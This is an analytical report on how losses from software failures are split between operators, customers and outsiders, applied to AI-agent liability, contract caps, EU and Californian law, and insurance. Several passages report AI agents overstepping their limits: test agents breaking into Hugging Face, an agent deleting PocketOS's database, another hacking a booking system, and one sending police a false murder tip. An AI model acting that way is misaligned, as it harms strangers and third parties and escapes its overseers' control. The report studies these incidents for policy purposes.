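| Everbright, 2013 | Everbright | $36m | | | up to $0.2m | | Poor: inferred from the price surge |
| PocketOS, 2026 | PocketOS | | | | | | The founder's account |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI | | | | $0 | | Company reports and California's complaint |

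Ten of the twelve cases have at least a rough figure for the operator's loss. Four have one for contract partners' losses, four have one for outsiders' losses, and none has both. The missing figures probably make the operator's share look too large, because firms add up their own losses for their accounts and nobody does the same for outsiders. Some of the ranges already include guesses for the missing losses. CrowdStrike's 3%, for example, is based partly on a guess of $1bn for passengers' and patients' losses.

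### How the shares change under other assumptions

The next table gives recalculated figures for five of the cases. The second column treats a different party as the operator, and the third excludes losses that were another party's gain. The last column doubles the losses of everyone except the operator to allow for unmeasured harm to the public.

| | Main estimate | Different operator | Transfers removed | Others' losses doubled |
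|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 86% | | 19–61% | 75% |
| NotPetya | 20% | about 0% (tax software firm) | 33% | 11% |
| Mirai attack on Krebs | 14% | 0% (manufacturers) | 14% | 7% |
| Flash crash | 13% | 1% or less (management company) | about 0% | 7% |
| CrowdStrike, Fortune 500 only | 6% | 15% (CrowdStrike and Delta) | 10% | 3% |

Removing transfers matters most for Knight, because nearly all of its trading loss was someone else's gain. If its real costs were only the $11m of professional fees, out of a net loss of $60m, its share was 19%. Including the writedown of its business raises that share to 61%. The share for the fund in the flash crash drops to about zero, because its whole loss went to the people who bought its futures. The NotPetya and CrowdStrike figures assume that half of the customers' losses were transfers.

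Knight bore a larger share of the cost of its failure than CrowdStrike did in every column. The NotPetya companies also bore a larger share than CrowdStrike, unless the tax software firm counts as the operator. Knight's share is larger than the NotPetya companies' share too, but not if transfers are excluded and Knight's real costs were low. The ranges for NotPetya, Mirai and the flash crash overlap too much to rank them.

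Doubling everyone else's losses in every case can't change the order. The order would change only if the error were much larger in one case than in another. Knight's share would fall to NotPetya's 20% only if other traders had lost about $2.4bn, 24 times the only estimate. CrowdStrike's share would rise to 20% if its customers had lost only $1.5bn in total.

The CrowdStrike figure could be right. Fortune (2024) reported two other forecasts of insured losses from the outage, $300m to $1bn from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400m to $1.5bn from the analytics firm CyberCube. If insurance covered 10% to 20% of losses, as Parametrix assumed, those forecasts imply a total loss of between $1.5bn and $15bn. The bottom of that range is hard to believe, since Delta and United alone reported losses of more than $600m.

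Incentive ratios separate the cases more clearly than shares do. The ratio was at least 1.6 for Knight, even after tax relief, and probably between 0.2 and 0.4 for the NotPetya companies. For CrowdStrike it was between 0.06 and 0.13, or up to 0.30 if Delta wins its full claim. Knight therefore lost more than society did, while CrowdStrike and the NotPetya companies probably lost much less.

### Why the cases have no useful average

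The main estimates for the five cases average 28%. Without Knight, the average is 13%. Weighting each case by the size of its losses gives 18%. None of these numbers describes a typical software failure, because the cases were chosen for being famous and having some figures available, not at random.

Famous cases are also far larger than ordinary ones. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), by the cyber-incident data firm Cyentia Institute, examined 50 extreme events that each harmed several organisations. Their median loss was $90m, compared with about $200,000 for a typical incident. The share of these large losses that falls on third parties may be a poor guide to the share in ordinary incidents.

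The losses were also measured in different ways, so averaging them would treat different kinds of figures as if they were the same. The figure for Knight comes from its accounts, the one for CrowdStrike's customers from a model, and the one for customers of the firms NotPetya hit from a statistical comparison of profits.

### Wider evidence from company breaches

The Cyentia Institute's *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2025) is probably the largest study of how cyber losses spread between firms. It covers more than 1,500 incidents from 2008 to 2024 in which a breach at one firm harmed others. Together, these incidents harmed more than 12,000 other firms. The firm where the incident began had a median loss of $4.7m, ten times the median for incidents that stayed within one firm.

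The study reports that the central firm still carries most of the total cost, but also that each downstream firm now loses about as much as the central firm. These findings seem to conflict, because with about eight downstream firms per incident, equal losses would leave the central firm with only a ninth of the total, or 11%.

Both can be true, because downstream losses have risen over time while the total goes back to 2008. A few very large losses at central firms also make up much of the total. The worst-hit 5% of central firms lost at least $371m each, 79 times the median. Many downstream firms probably have no recorded loss. The central firm's share could therefore be well above half across the whole period but much lower in a typical recent incident.

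The data have other limits. *Policy Implications Of Faulty Risk Models And How To Fix Them* (Baker, 2020) reports that an earlier edition used a commercial database of 92,000 events from publicly verifiable sources and found 813 suitable incidents, each affecting between 3 and 131 firms. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) likewise counts only incidents that reached the public record. Its quarterly count rose from about 450 in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, though some of that rise may reflect better reporting. The studies of spreading losses also count organisations rather than individuals, so a stranded passenger would not appear in them.

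Most of this evidence is about attacks. The Cyentia Institute's *Ripples Across the ATT&CK Surface* analysed nearly 900 incidents and found that break-ins to computer systems were associated with 90% of the losses. But accidental disclosures of data were twice as common as deliberate harm by insiders and 800 times as expensive.

Insurance claims also show losses spreading from one firm to another. BetaNews' *Third-party risk is biggest cybersecurity blind spot* reports that, at one insurer, ransomware attacks on policyholders made up 43% of claims with losses and attacks on their vendors another 18%. Nearly a third of the ransomware claims began at a vendor. These percentages are shares of claims, not of dollars, so they don't show how much of the loss the vendors bore.

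### Five possible explanations

Twelve cases can't separate five explanations statistically, but comparing similar cases shows where each one works.

**Whose money and data the software acts on** is the best guide to whether the operator bears a loss. Knight's router was filling customers' orders, but the unwanted shares ended up in Knight's own account, so Knight took the loss. Citigroup and Mizuho likewise had to cover losses on orders their staff had mistyped. CrowdStrike's file crashed other people's computers. But software that acts on the operator's own property can still harm others. The mutual fund in the flash crash was selling its own futures, yet others probably bore 87% of the loss because they were trading at the prices its sale had pushed down.

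Victims with a contract usually got something back, subject to any cap in the contract. CrowdStrike's concessions came to about 2% of the Fortune 500's estimated loss, the Korean exchange recovered 8% of its claim against HanMag, and Mizuho recovered 26% of its loss from the Tokyo exchange. Most victims without a contract got little or nothing, including Krebs and the passengers who sued CrowdStrike, but an outside investor won half of the assessed damages from Samsung Securities.

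A contract seems to help a customer partly because the customer can leave. CrowdStrike offered its discounts and flexible payment terms to reassure and retain customers, according to the broadcaster WKZO. But a contract can also limit how much the customer recovers, as Delta's will if its liability cap holds.

An operator's capital relative to the harm affects who bears the cost once the operator owes the money. Knight and HanMag both had to pay for their trades within days. Knight found new investors in time, while most of HanMag's loss fell on other brokers. CrowdStrike bore a small share of the cost because it has owed little so far. It could have paid far more. The $360m it bore was 9% of the cash it held at the time of the outage, and by July 2026 its cash had grown to $5.0bn, according to CrowdStrike (2026).

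**The number of machines running the same software** mainly affects the operator's share of the cost when the machines belong to other people. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file once for everyone, but its customers had to repair millions of computers by hand. If customers lost $10bn in total, they lost about $1,200 a computer, compared with $42 a computer for CrowdStrike.

Differences between customers' systems kept the total down. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, Fortune reported, but the outage disrupted only about 25% of the 500. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that software companies suffered less because they mostly run Linux, and the faulty file affected only Windows. NotPetya cost the advertising firm WPP just $15m, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute partly to its systems not being fully connected to one another.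 In the Cyentia Institute's 50 extreme events, attacks through shared software caused the biggest losses and harmed the most firms.

Victims can't be compensated unless they can trace the cause of the harm, but tracing it doesn't guarantee compensation. CrowdStrike's customers quickly learned what had crashed their computers but recovered very little of their losses. When nobody can trace the harm, as with most hijacked cameras, the operator pays no compensation and doesn't lose customers.

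Many victims may never start looking for a cause. Black Kite's *2026 third party breach report* (2026) estimates that vendors' breaches in 2025 affected about 26,000 companies that nobody publicly named. Black Kite sells tools for monitoring vendors, so it has an interest in a high estimate, and some of the unnamed companies may have been told privately.

The gap between Knight and CrowdStrike comes mostly from whose property was at stake and how many customers ran the software. The gap between Knight and HanMag comes mostly from differences in capital. For CrowdStrike, the contract cap could matter more than any of these factors, because a full win for Delta would more than double CrowdStrike's share of the cost.

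### An AI agent that trades its user's money

An agent trading its user's money resembles Knight's router, because the user is the first to lose money on bad trades. Suppose a user gives an agent $50,000 and it loses $40,000. If nobody else is harmed, the user bears the whole loss and so has a strong reason to be careful.

Knight wrote and ran its own software, so the firm that lost the money could also have fixed the fault. An agent's user can set spending limits or choose another agent, but usually can't repair the model. If the company selling the agent could have prevented the loss, it also fits the definition of an operator. If it lost that user's $240 annual subscription, it would bear only 0.6% of the cost. The agent case is closer to the flash crash, where the fund's investors lost money on a sale that the management company ran.

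The comparison with Knight also fails if the agent can borrow. Any loss beyond the user's $50,000 would then fall on the broker, as most of HanMag's loss fell on other firms. Knight was also one firm with one faulty router, while many users may run the same agent. If 100,000 of them each sold $40,000 of shares at once, the total would be $4bn, about the size of the sale that probably triggered the flash crash. Much of the loss could then fall on investors who had never used the agent.

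### One vendor's model in thousands of firms

A vendor whose model runs in thousands of firms is in much the same position as CrowdStrike. One faulty update could cause trouble for all those firms, and the vendor's contracts may cap what it owes them. The firms' own customers would have no contract with the vendor.

CrowdStrike's file crashed computers in the same way and at nearly the same time, which made the cause obvious. A model's mistakes depend on the task, instructions and tools each firm gives it. The same flaw might lose one firm a database in March and make another send wrong invoices in June, and neither would know the cause was shared. If 10,000 firms lost $20,000 each, the total would be $200m, but few would find it worthwhile to sue. By contrast, Parametrix put the average loss for an affected Fortune 500 company in the CrowdStrike outage at $44m. Scattered losses would also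 damage the vendor's reputation less.

Firms using AI agents have more control than CrowdStrike's customers did, so the vendor is less clearly the operator. CrowdStrike's customers could not delay the faulty file, but PocketOS could have limited what its agent could delete. A vendor can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within minutes, but that does not recover deleted records or payments the agent has already sent.

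### An agent that acts on strangers' systems

The break-ins at Hugging Face resemble a botnet attack because the victim had no agreement with the operator about the test and noticed the harm first. Tracing was also difficult, as the RubyGems activity showed.

The cases are less alike in who can stop the harm. An owner who secured one camera would hardly have weakened the attack on Krebs. OpenAI ran all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have stopped the whole attack. It also has records of what its agents did, staff who can read them, and enough money to compensate victims. A camera's owner usually has no such records or staff, though they may have the money. Once someone identifies the lab, victims and regulators can pursue one company instead of thousands of households.

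The operators' own costs also differ. Mirai cost each device owner too little to notice, while OpenAI may have spent more than its victims lost. OpenAI therefore has a much stronger reason than the device owners to prevent the next attack, but only if someone would trace the attack to it.

The botnet comparison fits better when an individual runs a freely available model on a rented server. If that agent breaks into a stranger's system, the person running it may not notice, may be hard to identify and may have little money to pay for the damage. But that person chose to give the agent a task and could shut it down, whereas most people with a hijacked camera didn't know it was doing anything besides filming.

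## What the cases imply for liability

Once someone traces an attack to an AI lab, the victims know whom to sue. Liability law then affects whether they recover anything, and can move part of the loss back to the operator. In the earlier cases, few operators avoided paying because they had been careful. Victims more often went unpaid because of a contract, the kind of loss, or an operator with no money.

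### Negligence and strict liability

Courts mostly apply a negligence rule, so a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm it caused. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was. Either rule can lead a firm to take the right amount of care, provided the court judges care correctly and the firm can afford the damages. But some harm happens despite proper care. Victims bear that harm under negligence, whereas strict liability makes the firm pay for it and so also affects whether the firm goes ahead with a risky activity.

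Suppose a lab values a test of its agents' hacking skills at $5m, and even a careful test exposes outsiders to $8m of expected harm. Under negligence, the careful lab owes nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $8m, so it cancels. Cancelling is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if the test would also give other companies $10m worth of warnings about flaws in their software, its total value is $15m, and strict liability prevents a test whose benefits exceed its expected harm. This is one reason Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the main rule for AI developers.

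Switching from negligence to strict liability would have changed few of the earlier cases, because most of the operators had skipped a simple precaution. Knight did not have a second person check its installation, CrowdStrike allegedly never tried its file on a computer, and OpenAI tested its agents without the guardrails it puts on its released products. A court could plausibly find each of them negligent.

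The clearest exception is the J-Com case, where the Tokyo exchange owed nothing for the bug that blocked Mizuho's cancellation. When Mizuho first tried to cancel, it had sold only 1,822 shares, about 4% of what it had sold by 9:33, so roughly 96% of its loss came later. If the exchange had been strictly liable for the bug, with the same 30% reduction for Mizuho's own carelessness, it would have owed about ¥27bn instead of ¥10.7bn.

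### Purely financial losses

In negligence cases, American and English courts usually refuse to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the victim's own property. A traveller whose laptop catches fire because of a faulty update can sue for the laptop and for the work she lost with it, but she usually can't sue the software company if the update grounds her flight and she loses the same amount of work. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise make a firm liable to an unlimited number of people.

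The rule would block claims by many of the outsiders in the earlier cases, including the truckers who waited at Maersk's ports. The passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike outage lost on other grounds and would probably have faced this rule next. The rule has exceptions, and courts in other countries can be more generous, as when an investor won damages from Samsung Securities. Courts have also disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property, which matters for AI agents because they mostly act on data.

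The table shows what would have happened if operators had compensated outsiders in full. It uses the middle estimates from the earlier sections, a net loss of $100m for the flash crash, and the guess that the Hugging Face attack cost outsiders $50m and OpenAI $10m.

| Case | Operator's share now | Share if outsiders are compensated | Incentive ratio now | Ratio if outsiders are compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
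| Knight | 86% | 100% | 10 | 12 |
| Flash crash (the fund) | 13% | 100% | 1 | 8 |
| CrowdStrike | 3% | 12% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Hugging Face | 17% | 100% | 0.17 | 1 |

The rule therefore makes economic sense for trading errors. Most of what the losers lost went to other traders, so making the operator repay the losers while the winners keep their gains would cost it far more than the net loss. The rule makes much less sense for outages and break-ins, where most of the harm is wasted time and repair work that benefits nobody.

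Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax the rule only where an AI model causes financial harm by doing something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it. Breaking into Hugging Face would qualify, since it would be a crime for a human hacker. A file that crashes computers would not, so airline passengers affected by the CrowdStrike outage would still get nothing.

### Contract caps and proof

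Unlike outsiders, contract partners have usually agreed to a liability cap. Strict liability would not remove that cap by itself, so a business that buys an AI agent under terms like Delta's would still have to prove gross negligence to recover more than the cap.

Victims also have to prove who caused the harm and, under negligence, what the operator did wrong. That is hard when the evidence is in the operator's logs or in a model that nobody can fully explain. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box" (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). She said that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

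Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models that plainly malfunction or do something that would be a crime if a person did it. Victims could then take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help Hugging Face, which knows who attacked it, but not a company that has not worked out that an AI agent caused its loss.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm's limited assets weaken liability, because the firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to them.

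Suppose a firm worth $50m has a 1% chance of causing $1bn of harm. The expected harm is $10m, but the firm can lose at most $50m, so it expects to pay only $0.5m. It therefore has a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm, even if every victim sues and wins. It may also take on a project that isn't worth the risk, because it counts only $0.5m of the $10m as a cost.

Shavell found that the shortage of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $0.4m safeguard would halve the chance of the accident and prevent $5m of expected harm. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut the firm's expected payments from $0.5m to $0.25m. That saves less than the safeguard costs, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a firm with the safeguard owes nothing if the court accepts it as reasonable care. Buying it then saves the full $0.5m, so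 the firm does. If the safeguard cost $1m, the firm would skip it under either rule, even though it would prevent five times that amount in expected harm.

Shavell assumed that spending on care doesn't reduce the money available for damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found that the ranking of the two rules can reverse without that assumption, because a firm facing ruin has less to lose after spending money on safeguards. In this example the effect is only about $2,000 and doesn't change the result.

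HanMag, Intellect Service and the young men suspected of running Kimwolf all lacked the money to pay for the harm. A stricter liability rule would mostly have produced larger unpaid judgments against them.

Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, safety regulation and prison. A government could also require a minimum level of assets, but this would keep out some firms that ought to operate. In the example, a $1bn minimum would exclude a firm with fewer assets even if it was willing to pay the full $10m of expected harm. Another remedy is to make a richer party, such as a parent company, liable too. This works best when the richer party can control what the firm does. It is relevant to AI agents because small businesses often run agents built on a much larger company's model.

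### American law on AI agents

Americans harmed by an AI agent mostly have to rely on existing negligence law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, but nobody has settled what safeguards are reasonable. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

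In California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else's carelessness. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46.

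OpenAI therefore can't avoid liability in a Californian court just by arguing that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. It could argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack, although its agents' hijacking of two Hugging Face accounts in May would weaken that argument. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so it would not by itself have changed the operator's share of the cost in any of the earlier cases.

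In October 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading labs to disclose incidents involving rogue agents and to help the affected organisations repair the damage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. If the labs comply, some repair costs will shift from third parties to the labs without a lawsuit. But labs can only disclose incidents they know about. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company seems to have discovered this only months later, while searching old logs.

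### The European Union's new product rules

European law is about to make manufacturers more liable for harm to individuals, but not for harm to businesses. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a summary by the European Parliament. It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. If a defect harms someone, the manufacturer must pay even if no one proves it was at fault, and no contract can cap what it owes the victim.

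A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. As long as it controls the software, it is also liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI companies may well try this defence, though countries can remove it for particular kinds of product.

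The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

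Under these rules, individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for leaked data or purely financial loss. Businesses can't claim for their own losses. If an agent deletes a woman's only copies of her family photos, she can claim the cost of recovering them unless she also used the files for work. She could, however, claim for a damaged laptop that she used for both work and personal purposes.

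The directive would therefore have changed very little in the earlier cases. PocketOS and its customers are businesses, and the airline passengers affected by the CrowdStrike outage lost money. The main exception would be a patient injured because a crashed hospital computer delayed treatment, if the patient could show that the crash caused the injury. The directive wouldn't help someone whose AI agent trades badly either. JPMorgan makes customers bear its agent's losses, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover lost money.

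The directive also doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the known losses fell on businesses. Even an individual harmed by the attack might have no claim. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product it neither placed on the market nor put into service, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the attack as arising from internal evaluations.

Each member state must also turn the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country does so, victims there usually can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

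The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for both businesses and individuals to prove fault and causation in AI cases, but national law would still have determined which losses count. It could have helped a victim like Hugging Face in countries that compensate financial loss even when the parties have no contract.

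The withdrawal is still controversial. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, so it gives companies a reason to take care without compensating the people they harm.

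### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to play a much larger role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that the main policy problem is that labs impose risks on others without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American courts apply strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and can seriously harm others even when everyone is careful.

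The comparison with blasting fits some AI agents better than others. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is unusual and dangerous, but asking an agent to do a routine coding job, as PocketOS did, is common and usually harmless. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also favours strict liability but acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical harm. Hugging Face would gain little from strict liability unless courts or state legislatures extended it to financial losses.

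Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem Shavell described. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or two million. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge companies for such disasters in advance. When a smaller accident showed that a company had been running the larger risk, courts would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss.

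Suppose one in every 10,000 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face did $2tn of harm, and the lab responsible could pay only $500bn. No court could collect the other $1.5tn. To cover that shortfall across the 9,999 ordinary break-ins, the lab would owe about $150m for each, on top of compensation for the actual harm. OpenAI's liability would then be several times the $50m guessed above for outsiders' losses. But the result depends almost entirely on the one-in-10,000 figure. If only one break-in in a million led to such a disaster, the extra charge would be about $1.5m.

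A court would have little evidence for choosing between those numbers, which seems to be the proposal's biggest weakness. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledges that current American law greatly limits punitive damages, so the law would have to change first.

Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Keeping test agents off the internet would probably reduce both risks. Blocking them only from Hugging Face would prevent a repeat of the accident but do little to prevent a disaster. He accepts that, without this limit, companies might concentrate on avoiding small, visible accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

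The method also fails if a disaster comes without smaller accidents first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability can't easily make a lab pay for pushing its rivals to move faster and take less care.

Of the older cases, CrowdStrike's is the most likely to have qualified for such damages, because testing files before release protects against both ordinary outages and outages far too large for the company to pay for.

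### Innovation, causation and careless victims

Kahn warns that strict liability could restrict open-source AI and lead labs to compete with their customers. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it or charge each user for the risk. A lab that must pay for its customers' accidents might prefer to do the customers' work itself and keep the profit.

Liability is meant to prevent some activity, since a product that does more harm than good should not exist. The objection that it reduces activity is stronger when a product benefits many people who don't pay for it, as free software often does. For this reason, the EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A business that builds such software into its own product is liable instead.

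Liability can also discourage openness. Ramakrishnan worries that AI developers will investigate and disclose fewer risks if each discovery can be used against them. Courts could offset this by making developers pay higher damages for incidents they hid, in line with Shavell's rule that damages should rise when injurers sometimes escape liability.

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on harm from AI agents, describes the opposite approach, which gives companies immunity from lawsuits in return for audits and disclosure. This might have revealed more of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents, but the victims would still have borne their losses.

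Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still show what the operator caused. Since the flaws in JFrog's software already existed, a court would have to decide how much of the repair cost OpenAI should bear. The EU's presumptions would help a victim with technical complexity, but they don't establish what would have happened without the agents.

Victims can also have cheaper ways to prevent harm than operators do. If a $1,000 backup would have prevented a $50,000 loss at PocketOS, a rule that made Anthropic pay the full $50,000 would give PocketOS little incentive to buy one. Courts can keep that incentive by reducing the award when the victim was careless. AB 316 does not rule out such reductions, and the EU directive allows them.

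This objection applies mainly to contract partners, who choose the software and control their own systems. Delta's passengers could not have restarted its computers, and Hugging Face could not have supervised OpenAI's tests. The case for making operators compensate outsiders in full is therefore stronger than the case for overriding the liability caps that businesses agree to.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

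Often one firm develops the model behind an AI agent and another, the deployer, puts the agent to work. Axios reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user had given it an ordinary task, and the model's developer and the company that built the agent were in a much better position than he was to stop it from hacking.

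Lior thinks the leading labs should often bear the main responsibility, with a share for firms that host or deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm. A sensible way to divide the loss is by what each party could have done to prevent it and how cheaply. PocketOS could have kept a separate backup, Cursor could have blocked destructive commands, and Railway could have asked for confirmation. Anthropic could have trained its model to stop and ask, which would have protected every firm that used the model, but Anthropic could not see which of PocketOS's files contained a dangerous access key. On these facts, PocketOS, Cursor and Railway probably deserve more of the blame than Anthropic, though a developer deserves most of the blame for a flaw that appears across thousands of firms.

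The division matters most when the deployer can't pay. Suppose an agent causes outsiders $10m of harm, and a court blames the developer for 30% and the deployer, which has only $1m, for 70%. If each pays no more than its own share, the victims receive $3m from the developer and $1m from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole amount from either party, so they would receive $1m from the deployer and $9m from the developer. The developer could then try to recover the extra $6m from the deployer.

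The EU directive makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable, including those that supply a defective component. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company built the model. Porcaro suggests a similar rule in the US for the company that hosts a model and the person or firm using it.

This would sometimes make a developer pay for a deployer's carelessness, but it would also give the developer a reason to set conditions, charge riskier customers more, or refuse to supply them. It would work less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't do any of those things.

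Joint liability could have helped the rental companies that used PocketOS, because they could have pursued larger companies as well as a small software firm. It might also have helped the brokers who covered HanMag's loss, since an employee of HanMag's software supplier made the original mistake. It would have made little difference to NotPetya's victims, because there was no richer company to pursue alongside Intellect Service.

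## What the cases imply for insurance

Liability insurance can provide money that a small firm doesn't have. Intellect Service could never have paid NotPetya's victims, but an insurer might have paid some of them. Insurers can also encourage care by charging careful firms less or refusing to cover careless ones. But liability insurance pays outsiders only when the operator owes them compensation, and most outsiders in the earlier cases had no successful claim.

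### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

The firm in the earlier example is worth $50m and has a 1% chance of causing $1bn of harm. Under strict liability and without insurance, it skips a $1m safeguard that would halve the risk. If the law made it insure the full $1bn, a premium that just covered the expected harm would be $10m without the safeguard and $5m with it. If the insurer could check the safeguard, the firm would save $5m in premiums by spending $1m.

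If an insurer can't check whether a firm has safeguards, it charges the same premium with or without them. The firm then has no financial reason to buy any, and may take less care than it did without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, as United's insurers did with the first $50m of its loss from the CrowdStrike outage.

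A low limit also weakens the incentive. With only $100m of cover, the safeguard saves the firm $0.5m in premium and $0.25m in its own expected loss, a total of $0.75m, but costs $1m.

Insurers don't yet have good ways to judge how carefully a firm uses AI agents. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents. In 329 of them, no standard cyber control would have helped, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally's company could benefit from that finding, but the PocketOS case is consistent with it. Patching and login checks keep intruders out, but PocketOS's agent already had access through a working key.

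*When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that insurers have started asking for other evidence, such as records of bias testing and rules for human review. If an answer on the application was wrong, the insurer can refuse a claim, which may leave the victim unpaid as well.

Insurers also depend on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $20,000 in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $2m a year and rarely much more. If they all run the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200m in the remaining year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs access to $200m to cover the claims.

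### Why first-party cover does little for outsiders

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and third-party cover pays claims that others bring against the policyholder. First-party cover could have paid PocketOS to restore its database, but not the rental companies for their missed bookings. Third-party cover could have paid the rental companies if PocketOS was liable to them. A liability policy of any size would pay nothing to the passengers who sued CrowdStrike, because the courts have so far rejected their claims.

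Victims can buy their own insurance, as some of CrowdStrike's customers did. This spreads their losses but gives the operator no more reason to take care, unless the victims' insurers can recover their payouts from the operator.

### Southwest's ten-year dispute

A router failed at Southwest Airlines on 20 July 2016 and the backup did not take over as expected, according to View from the Wing. Over three days, about 476,000 customers had flights cancelled or delayed by at least two hours. Southwest, the operator, put its loss at more than $77m.

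Weeks earlier, the airline had bought cover for system failures in layers from several insurers. AIG and three others had paid $50m by March 2018. The next $10m was Liberty's, and it refused to pay. Graves (2024), in *Southwest Airlines Company v. Liberty Insurance Underwriters*, the appeals court's opinion in the case, lists the costs Liberty disputed:

| Disputed cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Half-price promotional codes | $16.6m |
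| Refunds for alternative travel | $7.4m |
| Travel vouchers | $6.6m |
| Frequent-flyer points | $3.6m |
| Advertising for an extended sale | $1.2m |

Without this $35.4m, Southwest's covered loss would be about $42m and Liberty would owe nothing. Liberty argued that Southwest had chosen to spend the money, so the failure had not caused the costs. A trial judge agreed in 2022, but the appeals court reversed the ruling, holding that the insurance can cover a cost even if the airline chose to incur it. Liberty warned that this would let Southwest decide the size of its own loss. The court answered that the failure must still have caused each cost, and that insurance should not leave the airline better off than it would have been without the failure.

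Southwest won again in January 2026, but only on some points. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court read "but for" in the policy's definition of loss to mean "except for". The court also let Southwest continue with a claim that Liberty had acted in bad faith, which could lead to triple damages, but did not order Liberty to pay. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendation of the United States Magistrate Judge* (2025), which the court accepted, expressly left open whether the policy covers the disputed costs.

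Insurers have covered about 65% of Southwest's loss so far, and would cover 78% if Southwest wins the last $10m. This gives the airline less reason to prevent the next failure, unless its insurers raise its premiums or demand better systems.

The disputed payments to customers averaged about $72 each, mostly in discounts and credits for future flights. The policy could cover these efforts to keep customers, but it excluded "consequential damages". As the court read that exclusion, Southwest would have had no cover if a passenger had sued over a business deal she missed because of her cancelled flight, one of the larger losses a customer might suffer.

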